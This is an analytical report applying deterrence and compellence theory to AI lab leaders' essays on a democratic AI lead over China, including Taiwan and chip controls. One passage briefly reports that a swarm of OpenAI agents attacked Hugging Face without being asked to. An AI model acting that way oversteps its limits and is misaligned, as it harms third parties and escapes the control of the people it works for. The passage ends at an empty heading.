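# Deterrence, compellence and counterproliferation in the case for AI superiority

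## Deterring, compelling and preventing: how threats work

China claims Taiwan, a democratically governed island off its coast, as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic ties with the island but is its most important backer and weapons supplier, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The two powers are also rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and leaders of American AI companies argue that democracies should hold a large lead over China in the technology. They expect this lead to make Beijing meet three demands: not to invade Taiwan; to change a policy, such as by dropping a territorial claim or accepting terms it dislikes; and not to build artificial general intelligence.

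Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the term "powerful AI" for AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Compute is the chips that developers use to train and run their models, and the processing capacity those chips supply.

Each of the demands is backed by a threat, but strategists use different terms depending on what is demanded. Deterrence means using a threat to persuade a rival not to start something. Compellence means using a threat to make a rival do something, stop something or give something up. Coercion covers both, and means influencing a rival's choice by threatening harm. Counterproliferation means active measures, up to sabotage and attack, to stop or reverse a rival's acquisition of a dangerous capability. Unlike the other terms, it is defined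 by what someone wants to prevent rather than by how they try to prevent it.

Most of this vocabulary goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, and his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In its second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he coined "compellence" for want of a better word, after rejecting "intimidation" and "compulsion". Some scholars say "coercion" when they mean only compellence, as Todd Sechser notes in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. Officials tend to call both kinds of threat deterrence. Joshua Pollack gives an example from the Taiwan Strait in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). John Foster Dulles, then US secretary of state, credited "deterrence" for the outcome of the 1954–55 crisis, although Chinese guns were already shelling the islands and the American nuclear threats aimed to make them stop. Pollack adds that Chinese military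 texts often use *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", to cover both deterrence and compellence. Chinese officials may therefore take an American promise only to deter as leaving room for compellence too.

### Who has to move, and by when

Schelling explains the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has done his part, and whoever comes along decides whether there is a crash. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way must drive at it too fast to stop in time, but still leave the other driver long enough to start the engine and get clear. In deterrence, the threatening side can make its preparations and wait, whereas in compellence it usually has to move first and often has to keep up the punishment until the rival acts.

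To deter an attack on Taiwan, Washington and Taipei can buy missiles, lay mines, announce commitments and then wait, ideally without ever having to act. To compel Beijing to change a policy, Washington has to start something, perhaps sanctions or a campaign of cyberattacks, and be able to bear it for as long as the pressure takes to work. That rules out many of the most frightening options. A deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because if it works it is never carried out. A threat of massive force is less useful for compelling a change, because nobody believes it until it is carried out, and by then the damage is done.

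A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat such as "If you cross the line, we shoot" does not. Without a deadline, the target can always put off complying, so the demand is only a posture. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it doesn't need to.

It is also harder to tell how much a compellent threat demands. "Stay where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" has no natural end. The Western garrison in Cold War West Berlin showed by its position what it would fight for. Schelling argues that if the same troops had pushed into East Berlin, the other side could not have told how much ground would satisfy them.

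Giving in to a deterrent threat is also easier to hide than giving in to a compellent one. A government that refrains from an attack can say that it never planned one. Schelling points out that China did not have to admit that American threats had kept it away from Formosa (now called Taiwan), and it kept promising to take the offshore island of Quemoy when it was ready. But when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, nobody would have believed that it had been about to remove them anyway.

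A deterred government can hide that a threat stopped it, which spares it embarrassment but also makes deterrence very hard to measure. In October 2026 the US diplomat Michael DeSombre said that strong deterrence and the prospect of severe repercussions would keep Beijing from acting, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). A week earlier, in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, people familiar with US thinking gave other reasons for doubting that an invasion of Taiwan would come before 2028: an anti-corruption campaign had delayed the Chinese military's preparations, and Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. Both accounts may be true. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much of the restraint comes from American threats, and some people inside it may not know either.

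Chinese companies are already training advanced models, so the demand "Do not build AGI" would require them to stop, even though it is worded as deterrence. Schelling observed that deterring somebody from continuing what he is already doing has some of the character of a compellent threat. The threatening side may have to act first, and it has to set a deadline. It must also say how much compliance is enough, which is easy for a discrete activity such as spy flights, where it can demand that there be none at all. He thought this was much harder for support to insurgents, which is complex, ill defined and difficult to observe, a description that also fits AI research rather well.

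Erica Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025). She distinguishes deterring the development of a superintelligent AI from deterring particular uses of military AI, and sees serious obstacles to deterring development. A state can hardly convey a clear threat against a capability it cannot describe, and it may have no reliable sign that a rival is near the tipping point. If everyone believes the capability would bring an enormous advantage, there may also be no threat big enough to deter a rival from pursuing it. She allows that a credible threat to data centres, energy supplies or access to advanced chips might shape a rival's calculation. This is roughly the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter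 bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The political scientist Reid Pauly makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, he calls denuclearization a compellent goal and warns that pursuing it can undermine deterrence.

A state can also start out deterring and find that it has to compel. The United States warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, but the Soviet Union put them there anyway, and President Kennedy then had to get them out. A blockade could not remove the missiles, but it gave him some of the advantages of the parked car, because once the navy was in place, the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision. A Chinese landing on Taiwan, or a blockade of it, would put the United States in Kennedy's position. It would have to demand that China withdraw, which is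 harder to enforce than a warning not to come.

### Force, punishment and denial

Coercion works through the rival's choice, while brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the rival's consent. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's book, is largely about this contrast. Force succeeds when a state uses it to overcome the enemy's strength. A threat has to work on the enemy's wants and fears, and the power to hurt is most successful when a state can hold it in reserve. Force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A strong enough army can expel, disarm, destroy or shut out an enemy, but it cannot by force alone make a government sign a treaty, open its laboratories to inspectors or behave well for ten years, because the government has to do those things itself.

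A single war can involve deterrence, compellence and direct force. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a primer for military officers, uses the Gulf War of 1990–91 as an example. After Iraq seized Kuwait, American troops first went to the region to deter it from moving into Saudi Arabia. In January 1991, the air strikes on Iraq served largely to compel it to leave Kuwait, while those on Kuwait mainly wore down the Iraqi forces there. An invasion backed up both sets of strikes and was meant to drive the Iraqi army out whatever Iraq's government decided.

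The same weapon can be used for brute force or for coercion, and often only the intent separates them. Suppose an American cyberattack disables a Chinese data centre. This is brute force if the aim is to stop the data centre from running, and coercion if the aim is to make Beijing fear another attack and to offer to spare it if it meets certain conditions.

Deterrence can work by punishment, which persuades a rival that an attack would bring it more harm than gain, or by denial, which persuades it that the attack would fail. American policy on Taiwan leans towards denial. The Straits Times reports that Washington has for years armed the island so that it can hold off Chinese forces until help arrives. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* (2026) quotes the defence strategy of January 2026, in which the Pentagon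 promises "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain. The chain includes Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines, but CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) notes that the document does not directly mention Taiwan.

*Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, gives two good reasons to prefer denial. A state can show in exercises that it has the means to defeat an attack, but it cannot so easily show that it would carry out a punishment afterwards. The same means are also still useful if deterrence fails. Schelling wrote of the American nuclear threat to Soviet society that a hundred million deaths would do nothing to stop the attack that had provoked them. But denial can be expensive, and a badly outnumbered defender may be able to threaten only punishment. NATO, which had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw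 Pact, relied on nuclear weapons for both denial and punishment.

Supply denial, despite the similar name, means withholding the inputs a rival needs, such as chips, whatever the rival decides. A ban on chip exports can work without persuading anyone, by leaving Chinese developers short of compute even if they remain as determined as before. In this respect it is closer to force than to a threat, and Schelling counts denying access among the things a country can do forcibly.

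### Methods and goals

Deterrence, compellence, supply denial and brute force are methods. Counterproliferation is a goal, and a government can pursue it by any of the four. The claim "A lead in AI would let us deter, compel and prevent" therefore mixes two methods with a goal, and somebody who promises to prevent Chinese AGI has not said how they would do it.

Counterproliferation can involve very different methods in pursuit of one goal. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how other states targeted Iraq's weapons programmes with sanctions and threats, and finally with an invasion. Counterproliferation partly overlaps with nonproliferation, which means limiting a capability's spread through treaties, inspections and supply controls. A chip embargo against a single rival, for example, could reasonably be called either.

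| Method | Goal: no invasion of Taiwan | Goal: a change of Chinese policy | Goal: no Chinese AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | "Attack and you will fail, or suffer for it" | Fits poorly, since the demand is for action | Fits a step that China has not yet taken |
| Compellence | Needed once an attack has begun: "go back" | "Do this by the deadline, or the pressure goes on" | "Stop, and show that you have stopped" |
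| Supply denial | May slow a military build-up | Wins nothing directly, though an offer to lift it might | Withhold chips and other inputs |
| Brute force | Defeat the invading force | Cannot produce consent | Destroy or disable data centres |

This way of sorting the aims is this report's own and does not come from a published critic. Lonergan comes close to part of it by distinguishing developing AI from using it, and by asking separately whether AI can itself be used to deter.

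The same assets can serve different purposes. The Straits Times reports that since his trip to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump has held off approving a package of arms for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and has called it a "negotiating chip". Supplying the weapons would be deterrence by denial. Trump's description makes the package something to trade for a change in Chinese policy, and the arms can't help defend Taiwan while he withholds approval.

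### When a target gives in

Whether a threat works depends largely on two of the target's beliefs. Credibility is the belief that the other side will carry out the threat if the target does not comply. Assurance is the belief that the other side will not carry it out if the target complies. Schelling insisted that a threat needs both. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop.

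A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. It is a simplification made for the present purpose and comes from none of the works named above. Let *b* be what the target gains by defying and *c* the harm that the other side threatens. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, of suffering that harm if it defies, and *a* the chance, again as the target sees it, of suffering it even if it complies. Defying is then worth *b* − *p* × *c*, and complying costs *a* × *c*. The target complies when

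(*p* − *a*) × *c* > *b*

If *b* is 20, *c* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1, the left side is 40. That is more than 20, so the target complies. If the target then grows suspicious and only *a* changes, rising to 0.4, the left side falls to 10. The target now defies, although the threat is as believable and painful as before.

More power to hurt does not help if the target expects harm anyway. Doubling *c* to 200, with *a* still at 0.4, raises the left side to 20, which is break-even and not yet enough. A state that has just doubled its power to hurt may also look less likely to stop. If *a* rises to 0.45, the left side is back at 10 and the target still defies the threat.

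The usual formula, given in the reference article *Deterrence theory*, compares the cost and likelihood of punishment with the benefit and likelihood of success. It leaves out *a*, but it shows how denial works, because an attack that will probably fail is worth less to the attacker. In the terms used here, denial lowers *b*. If better defences cut the suspicious target's expected gain from 20 to 8, with *a* still at 0.4 and *c* at 100, the left side remains 10, which now exceeds *b*. A state that its rival deeply distrusts may therefore still be able to deter by denial when its threats of punishment have stopped working.

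Schelling's contrasts fit the same terms. A government that surrenders publicly loses prestige it would have kept by defying, so compellence raises *b*. The target doesn't believe the coercer until the coercer makes some sacrifice, so *p* starts low. A demand without a natural end raises *a*, since the target has to wonder what comes after the first concession. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" is hard to trust without some proof that the coercer won't demand a second mile. A deterrer gives such proof every day it does not attack. These handicaps fit the studies Biddle cites, in which compellence works only about 35 percent of the time.

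A target expects harm partly because of the power of the state threatening it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a stronger state is more willing to fight, which makes its threats more believable but also makes it more likely to return with further demands. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a scenario in which China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. They varied whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or gone on to press Vietnam for more. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances against further demands less credible, while a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Because the respondents were ordinary citizens considering a hypothetical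 crisis, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size among real leaders. The theory also does not settle which effect of power is larger, and in some disputes more strength will still help the state making the threat.

Pauly finds further reasons in how governments bargain. Several states may be making threats at once, and a deal with one does not bind the others. A concession can also reveal something that invites new threats. For example, a government that admits to a secret programme shows its enemies where to look. By the end of the 1990s, Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had decided that no amount of compliance would get sanctions lifted. He told his advisers that the choice was to "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the terms above, *a* had risen to equal *p*, so no amount of harm could have made the left side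 positive.

Governments try to keep *a* down. In its 2026 strategy, the Pentagon declares that the American goal is not to dominate China, nor to "strangle or humiliate" it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Such statements are easy to make, and Beijing will probably judge them against Washington's actions on chips and arms. AI could make the task harder. Lonergan suggests that autonomous and very fast weapons may make a threat more credible, but may also undermine reassurance if nobody can call them off once the other side has complied.

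This calculation assumes that a state makes decisions as a single person would, but no state does. Schelling thought that Hitler could not be coerced but that some of his generals could, though the generals never gained control. Even when a threat and the assurance that comes with it are both credible, they may fail because the people they could persuade are not the ones in charge.

Pauly gives another reason for a high *a*, which applies when a state makes several demands of the same rival. If the state threatens a single punishment for all of them, meeting one demand brings the rival no relief. Schelling noticed this with his own children, when his vague threats of anger stopped working on one child as soon as another remarked that he was already angry. A Chinese government that expects the same pressure over Taiwan, trade policy and AGI would have a similar reason to ignore it. Pauly proposes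 attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that the target can avoid that punishment by meeting the demand.

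## What the essays ask AI superiority to do

Most of the case for a democratic lead in AI appears in seven texts published between June 2024 and September 2026. Six come from OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, or Anthropic itself. The earliest is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and describes a deal with China in more detail than the others.

The writers rarely use the words "deterrence" or "compellence", so sorting their passages by aim takes some interpretation, and a few passages fit two aims. They also want the lead in AI to keep China from dominating the democracies and to gain time to make AI safe. In their essays, the lab leaders write more about these two reasons than about anything they want Beijing to do.

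### The bargains of 2024

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that forecast AGI by 2027, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of that forecast). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It would probably even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively, by finding its submarines, infiltrating tiny drones and building thousands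 of interceptors.

He wants to use this advantage mainly to get a deal. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it should make China an offer, and China will know that its "only option is to come to the table". In return for safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, Washington would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he sets out terms for a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. They would "refrain from pursuing their own superintelligence projects", make safety commitments and accept limits on dual-use applications, while the United States would pledge not to use superintelligence offensively against them. The United States would also have to enforce the regime if necessary.

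Of the seven texts, Aschenbrenner's contains the plainest demand that rivals not build the most advanced AI. His goal is nonproliferation, but a country that already has a project would have to stop it, so the method there is compellence. He pairs the demand with a reward and an assurance, but does not say what the United States would do if China refused. He lists Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups, but not China, among those Washington must keep from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage.

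The assurance is also weaker than it looks, because the United States would make its offer when it would soon be able to disarm China with little loss to itself. Only its own restraint would then keep it to its pledge of noninterference. The Chinese government would have to estimate *a*, its chance of suffering harm even if it complied, and would have little reason to think that chance was low.

Aschenbrenner wants dominance before a deal because he expects any treaty between near equals to fail. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a crash programme. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheats gains a large advantage at once. He would rather copy the nuclear order, in which the United States offered help with civilian technology in exchange for nonproliferation, backed by American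 military power. But that order worked on states without the bomb. The Soviet Union and China both had it before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty did not make either give it up.

Deterrence gets little space in these chapters. Aschenbrenner mentions Taiwan chiefly because he puts AGI at about 2027, the year by which some observers thought China would be ready to invade. He fears that a world war could break out around then, but does not argue that an American lead would prevent an invasion.

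Seven weeks later Altman asked in the Washington Post who would control the future of AI. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology's benefits or authoritarians would use it to entrench their power, with "no third option". In an extract carried by OODA Loop (2024), he warns that authoritarian governments with a lead would force foreign companies to hand over user data, and would develop new ways of spying and new cyberweapons. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) describes the article as a set of steps for government and industry. *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* (Lockwood) quotes several of them: better security at AI companies, more infrastructure and a "commercial diplomacy policy". Altman wants a lead so that nobody can coerce the democracies, and these steps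 would not coerce anyone else, so it would be unfair to count him among those who want to use AI to extract concessions.

Amodei went further in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. He proposed an "entente strategy", which he called his current guess at the best approach. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and offer AI's benefits ("the carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This would isolate the worst adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, which was to "give up competing with democracies" in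 order to receive the benefits and "not fight a superior foe".

Telling a rival to "give up competing" or face a superior enemy is compellence, because the rival has to give something up. But the demand has no clear limit. China competes with democracies when it builds warships, sells electric cars, lends money to African governments and trains AI models. Amodei doesn't say which of these it would have to give up, or by when. Schelling objected that a demand to "cooperate" has no natural end, and the same objection applies to "give up competing".

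The rest of the essay makes the bargain harder to trust. Amodei hopes that democracies will use better AI to "win the information war" and to provide channels that autocracies cannot block. He imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia. He says democracies probably don't need to spread propaganda, only to counter attacks and let information flow. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would probably see little difference between that and propaganda. It could accept the bargain abroad and still face foreign AI that weakened its hold on power at home.

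The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* reads the two parts as a single plan, in which the benefits persuade autocracies to stop competing and the same technology then defeats their censorship. Amodei presents the second part more as a hope for what might follow than as a trick, but a suspicious government would probably read it as the commentary does. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some supporters of the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that the strategy harms American security.

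Amodei also hoped that the democracies could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one, an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Withholding chips, arming democracies and containing autocracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on AI's risks, Amodei puts much less weight on a grand bargain. His first defence against autocracies is supply denial. He would sell the CCP no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and he calls this perhaps the most important single action available. Chhabra (2025) had already made the same case for Anthropic in testimony to the US Senate in December 2025, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic had also stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

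The second defence is to arm democracies with AI. Amodei gives high priority to those already under attack, naming Ukraine and, because of cyberattacks, Taiwan. He says drones would likely be key to defending Taiwan. He writes about defending the island rather than deterring an invasion, but a defence that China could see and believe in would deter by denial. More generally, he thinks the only answer to autocratic threats is, at some level, to "match and outclass them militarily".

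Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons already do this job, since a country facing an army of autonomous drones can threaten a nuclear response. He is not sure the threat would work against powerful AI, which might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons survived, an attacker might ignore the threat, because a democracy might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but he would rather not rely on that.

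Amodei offers this as a reason for democracies not to fall behind. The same reasoning applies to China, but he doesn't discuss that. If a Chinese lead could cast doubt on whether American nuclear forces would survive, an American lead could do the same to Chinese forces, and Beijing would have the same reasons not to rely on their survival. He does mention in a footnote that differing views of the nuclear deterrent might be destabilizing.

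Amodei is vaguer about what the lead should do beyond defence. He writes that a coalition with predominance in AI could "contain" the autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Containing a state usually means keeping it from expanding, which is mostly deterrence. Limiting its abuse of its own citizens would mean changing its policy, which requires compellence or something more direct. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This would make no demand of the target, so it is closer to brute force than to coercion.

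He then describes a stronger version of his position, in which autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He raises this as a possibility rather than proposing it as policy, but it worsens the assurance problem, because a government told that its existence is unacceptable has no obvious way to comply.

Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped building AI, China and other authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop," he writes. He proposes instead to slow the autocracies "for a few years" by withholding chips and the equipment to make them. He says in a footnote that he doesn't think a longer delay is possible, because they will eventually build their own chips. He thinks the democracies could use this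 time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

### A deterrent and some leverage

Anthropic's own account, *2028* (May 2026), contrasts two futures. In one, the US government tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models through "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, the US government leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

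Anthropic discusses deterrence in one sentence, predicting that an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". The rest of the paragraph is about security professionals using AI to fix weaknesses in networks and make it harder for Chinese hackers to get in and stay in. In that context, the sentence could describe deterrence by denial against cyberattacks, but "overwhelming" suggests something broader, perhaps including the power to punish. Anthropic does not specify there what kind of aggression it means or how the United States would respond. The sentence does not mention Taiwan, so anyone who cites it as a claim about an invasion is adding their own interpretation.

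In a similarly short passage on concessions, Anthropic expects the United States to gain "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also says a lead is necessary to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. "Incentivize" could refer to rewards, such as access to American models, which are coercive only if withholding them amounts to a threat. The wording is much milder than the "superior foe" of 2024. Anthropic also hopes for peaceful relations and supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, although it expects the talks to go best when the United States is far ahead.

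Anthropic describes prevention as a delay, in which China would not match the advances that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. The company expects the contest to continue and rejects the idea that one side will at some point have won for good.

If the lead holds at 12 to 24 months, China always has roughly what the United States had one or two years earlier. So if American developers reach powerful AI in 2028, China reaches it by 2030, and both countries have a "country of geniuses", with the American one more advanced. Anthropic does not explain how much deterrence or leverage the United States would still have then. A growing lead, which Anthropic predicts, would help only if better AI keeps producing usable military or economic advantages.

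The writers also differ on how large a gap would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks that two years would mean complete dominance and that even months might be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's target is within Aschenbrenner's range but short of Amodei's three years. None of them shows how a lead in models would become a military lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that one country could have the best model while the other leads in robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI. He asks which specific capability would change what one side can do to the other.

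### The price of staying outside

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, separates some of the aims. It proposes a global coalition of democracies with six goals, including "managing the AI supply chain" and "mutual defense." Under the first, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Under the second, they would defend each other with AI, and against adversaries' AI, by producing enough cyberdefences and drones and by pooling research and intelligence.

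Amodei matches each goal to means that suit it, which answers part of the charge that lab leaders treat a lead as one all-purpose tool. He doesn't claim that withholding chips will protect an ally from invasion, or that drones will stop China from training models. The mutual defence item is close to deterrence by denial, though he leaves out the commitment that a deterrent threat would need. He doesn't say whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to fight, or whether Taiwan, given its diplomatic position, could join what he describes as a group of sovereign states.

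He also describes how the coalition would pressure countries outside it. He wants membership to be as attractive as possible, and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Outsiders would go without the coalition's chips and equipment, and would get AI's economic benefits more slowly than members. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would join. If not, democracies would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

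The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this Cold War logic in AI clothing. That fairly describes how the coalition would treat its adversaries, but it leaves out the open membership, which gives outsiders a better assurance than most of the other proposals do. A country that meets the standards gets in, shares in the chips and, Amodei says, keeps full authority over its own affairs.

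China would find the standards very hard to meet. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, and Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China's government operates a high-tech surveillance state. To get the chips, the government would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power, so *b*, the gain from defying, would be very large. Withholding chips costs the democracies some sales and may slow Chinese developers, but it seems unlikely to persuade a ruling party to weaken its hold on the country. The offer of membership would therefore probably make little difference to China, and the democracies would keep withholding chips.

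### Spending the lead

Amodei (2026) argued in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The last proposal is a real but cautious change from January, when he described himself as generally a sceptic about international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception.

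The lead still matters because it limits how far the democracies can slow down. Bauschard reports Amodei's view that they can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. If they slowed more, China could get ahead, which Amodei considers a "grave danger" because it could then dominate democracies militarily. He had told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

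Any part of the lead used for safety can't be used for anything else. Suppose American developers are 18 months ahead and spend 12 of those months making their models safer while China continues at full speed. Any deterrence or leverage then has to come from the remaining 6 months. An agreement that also slowed China down would avoid the loss, but Washington would then be asking China to cooperate while trying to stay ahead of it.

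Amodei's language may not help with that. A freelance policy adviser argues in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China can hardly be expected to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate.

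### Delay or prevention?

None of the lab leaders' texts explicitly proposes stopping China from ever building AGI. Altman wants to keep a lead, Amodei thinks that nobody could persuade China to stop and that withholding chips would gain only a few years, and Anthropic expects China to catch up with each advance a year or two later. Aschenbrenner does ask other countries to give up their superintelligence projects, but he was not a lab leader. The lab leaders also don't suggest bombing or sabotaging Chinese data centres, whereas proponents of MAIM want states to threaten such attacks.

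Readers who infer a plan for permanent prevention have some grounds. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and people who oppose that sale want to keep North Korea from ever having such weapons, not just delay it by two years. He also writes of an "existential imperative" to prevent the CCP from taking the lead, which readers can easily misremember as preventing it from having the technology. And he thinks that AI that helps design its successors could give the leader a runaway advantage, in which case a delay of a few years at the right moment might become permanent.

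The lab leaders' policy is probably delay, and Amodei, at least, has probably hoped for lasting superiority. Lasting superiority requires China to stay behind, but China could still have AGI. Chinese officials may not make that distinction, since they can see the word "contain" and chip controls with no end date.

The table sorts the main passages by aim. Its last column lists what a Chinese official would still need to know about the threat, the demand or the assurance.

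| Text | Passage | Aim | Means named | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | China's "only option is to come to the table" | Compellence | A lead of about two years, shared benefits, a promise of noninterference | Threat: what follows a refusal. Assurance: why China should trust the promise |
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Others "refrain from pursuing their own superintelligence projects" | Nonproliferation, by compellence where a project exists | Shared benefits, a pledge of no offensive use, enforcement if necessary | Threat: how to enforce this against a nuclear power |
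| Altman, July 2024 | "No third option" besides democratic or authoritarian AI | None of the three; he wants to stay ahead | Security, infrastructure, commercial diplomacy | No coercive threat or demand, so no assurance to give |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "Give up competing with democracies" | Compellence | Military superiority, shared benefits, blocked or delayed access to chips | Demand: what counts as competing, and by when. Assurance: whether the pressure at home would end |
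| Amodei, January 2026 | "Contain" autocracies and limit their abuses | Deterrence and compellence | Predominance in AI, military aid, intelligence operations | Demand: which abuses must end. Assurance: whether an autocracy could ever satisfy it |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Slow autocracies "for a few years" | Counterproliferation, as delay | Supply denial | What happens when China makes its own chips |
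| Anthropic, May 2026 | "A powerful deterrent to aggression" | Deterrence | An overwhelming AI advantage, better cyberdefence | Demand: which aggression. Threat: what response |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Significant leverage" over Beijing | Compellence, or bargaining with rewards | The lead and a stronger coalition | Demand: which terms. Threat: what China would lose by refusing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | China matches the advances of 2028 in "2029 or 2030" | Counterproliferation, as delay | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | How much the lead is worth once both sides have powerful AI |
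| Amodei, June 2026 | "Mutual defense" | Deterrence by denial, implicitly | Cyberdefences, drones, shared intelligence | Threat: whether members must fight for each other, and for Taiwan |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Make "the costs of remaining outside" clear | Compellence | Supply denial, benefits for members | Demand: how much China would have to change. Threat: whether the costs go beyond exclusion |
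| Amodei, September 2026 | Coordinate with autocracies "to the extent this is possible" | None of the three; he wants time for safety | Negotiation and verification | Assurance: whether a China that slowed down would get relief from chip controls |

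## Deterring an invasion of Taiwan

Anthropic predicts that an overwhelming American lead in AI would deter aggression, but it does not explain how. For a lead in models to help deter an invasion of Taiwan, someone has to find a military use for them, such as spotting ships, steering drones, defending networks or speeding up weapons production. Armed forces have to buy the equipment, train with it and keep it within reach of the Taiwan Strait. China's leaders then have to know about it and believe that Taiwan or the United States would use it. If any of these steps fails, even a very large lead in models adds little to deterrence.

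Lonergan compares AI to electricity because it improves military capabilities but is not one itself. How much AI could add therefore depends on what decides an invasion.

### What decides an invasion

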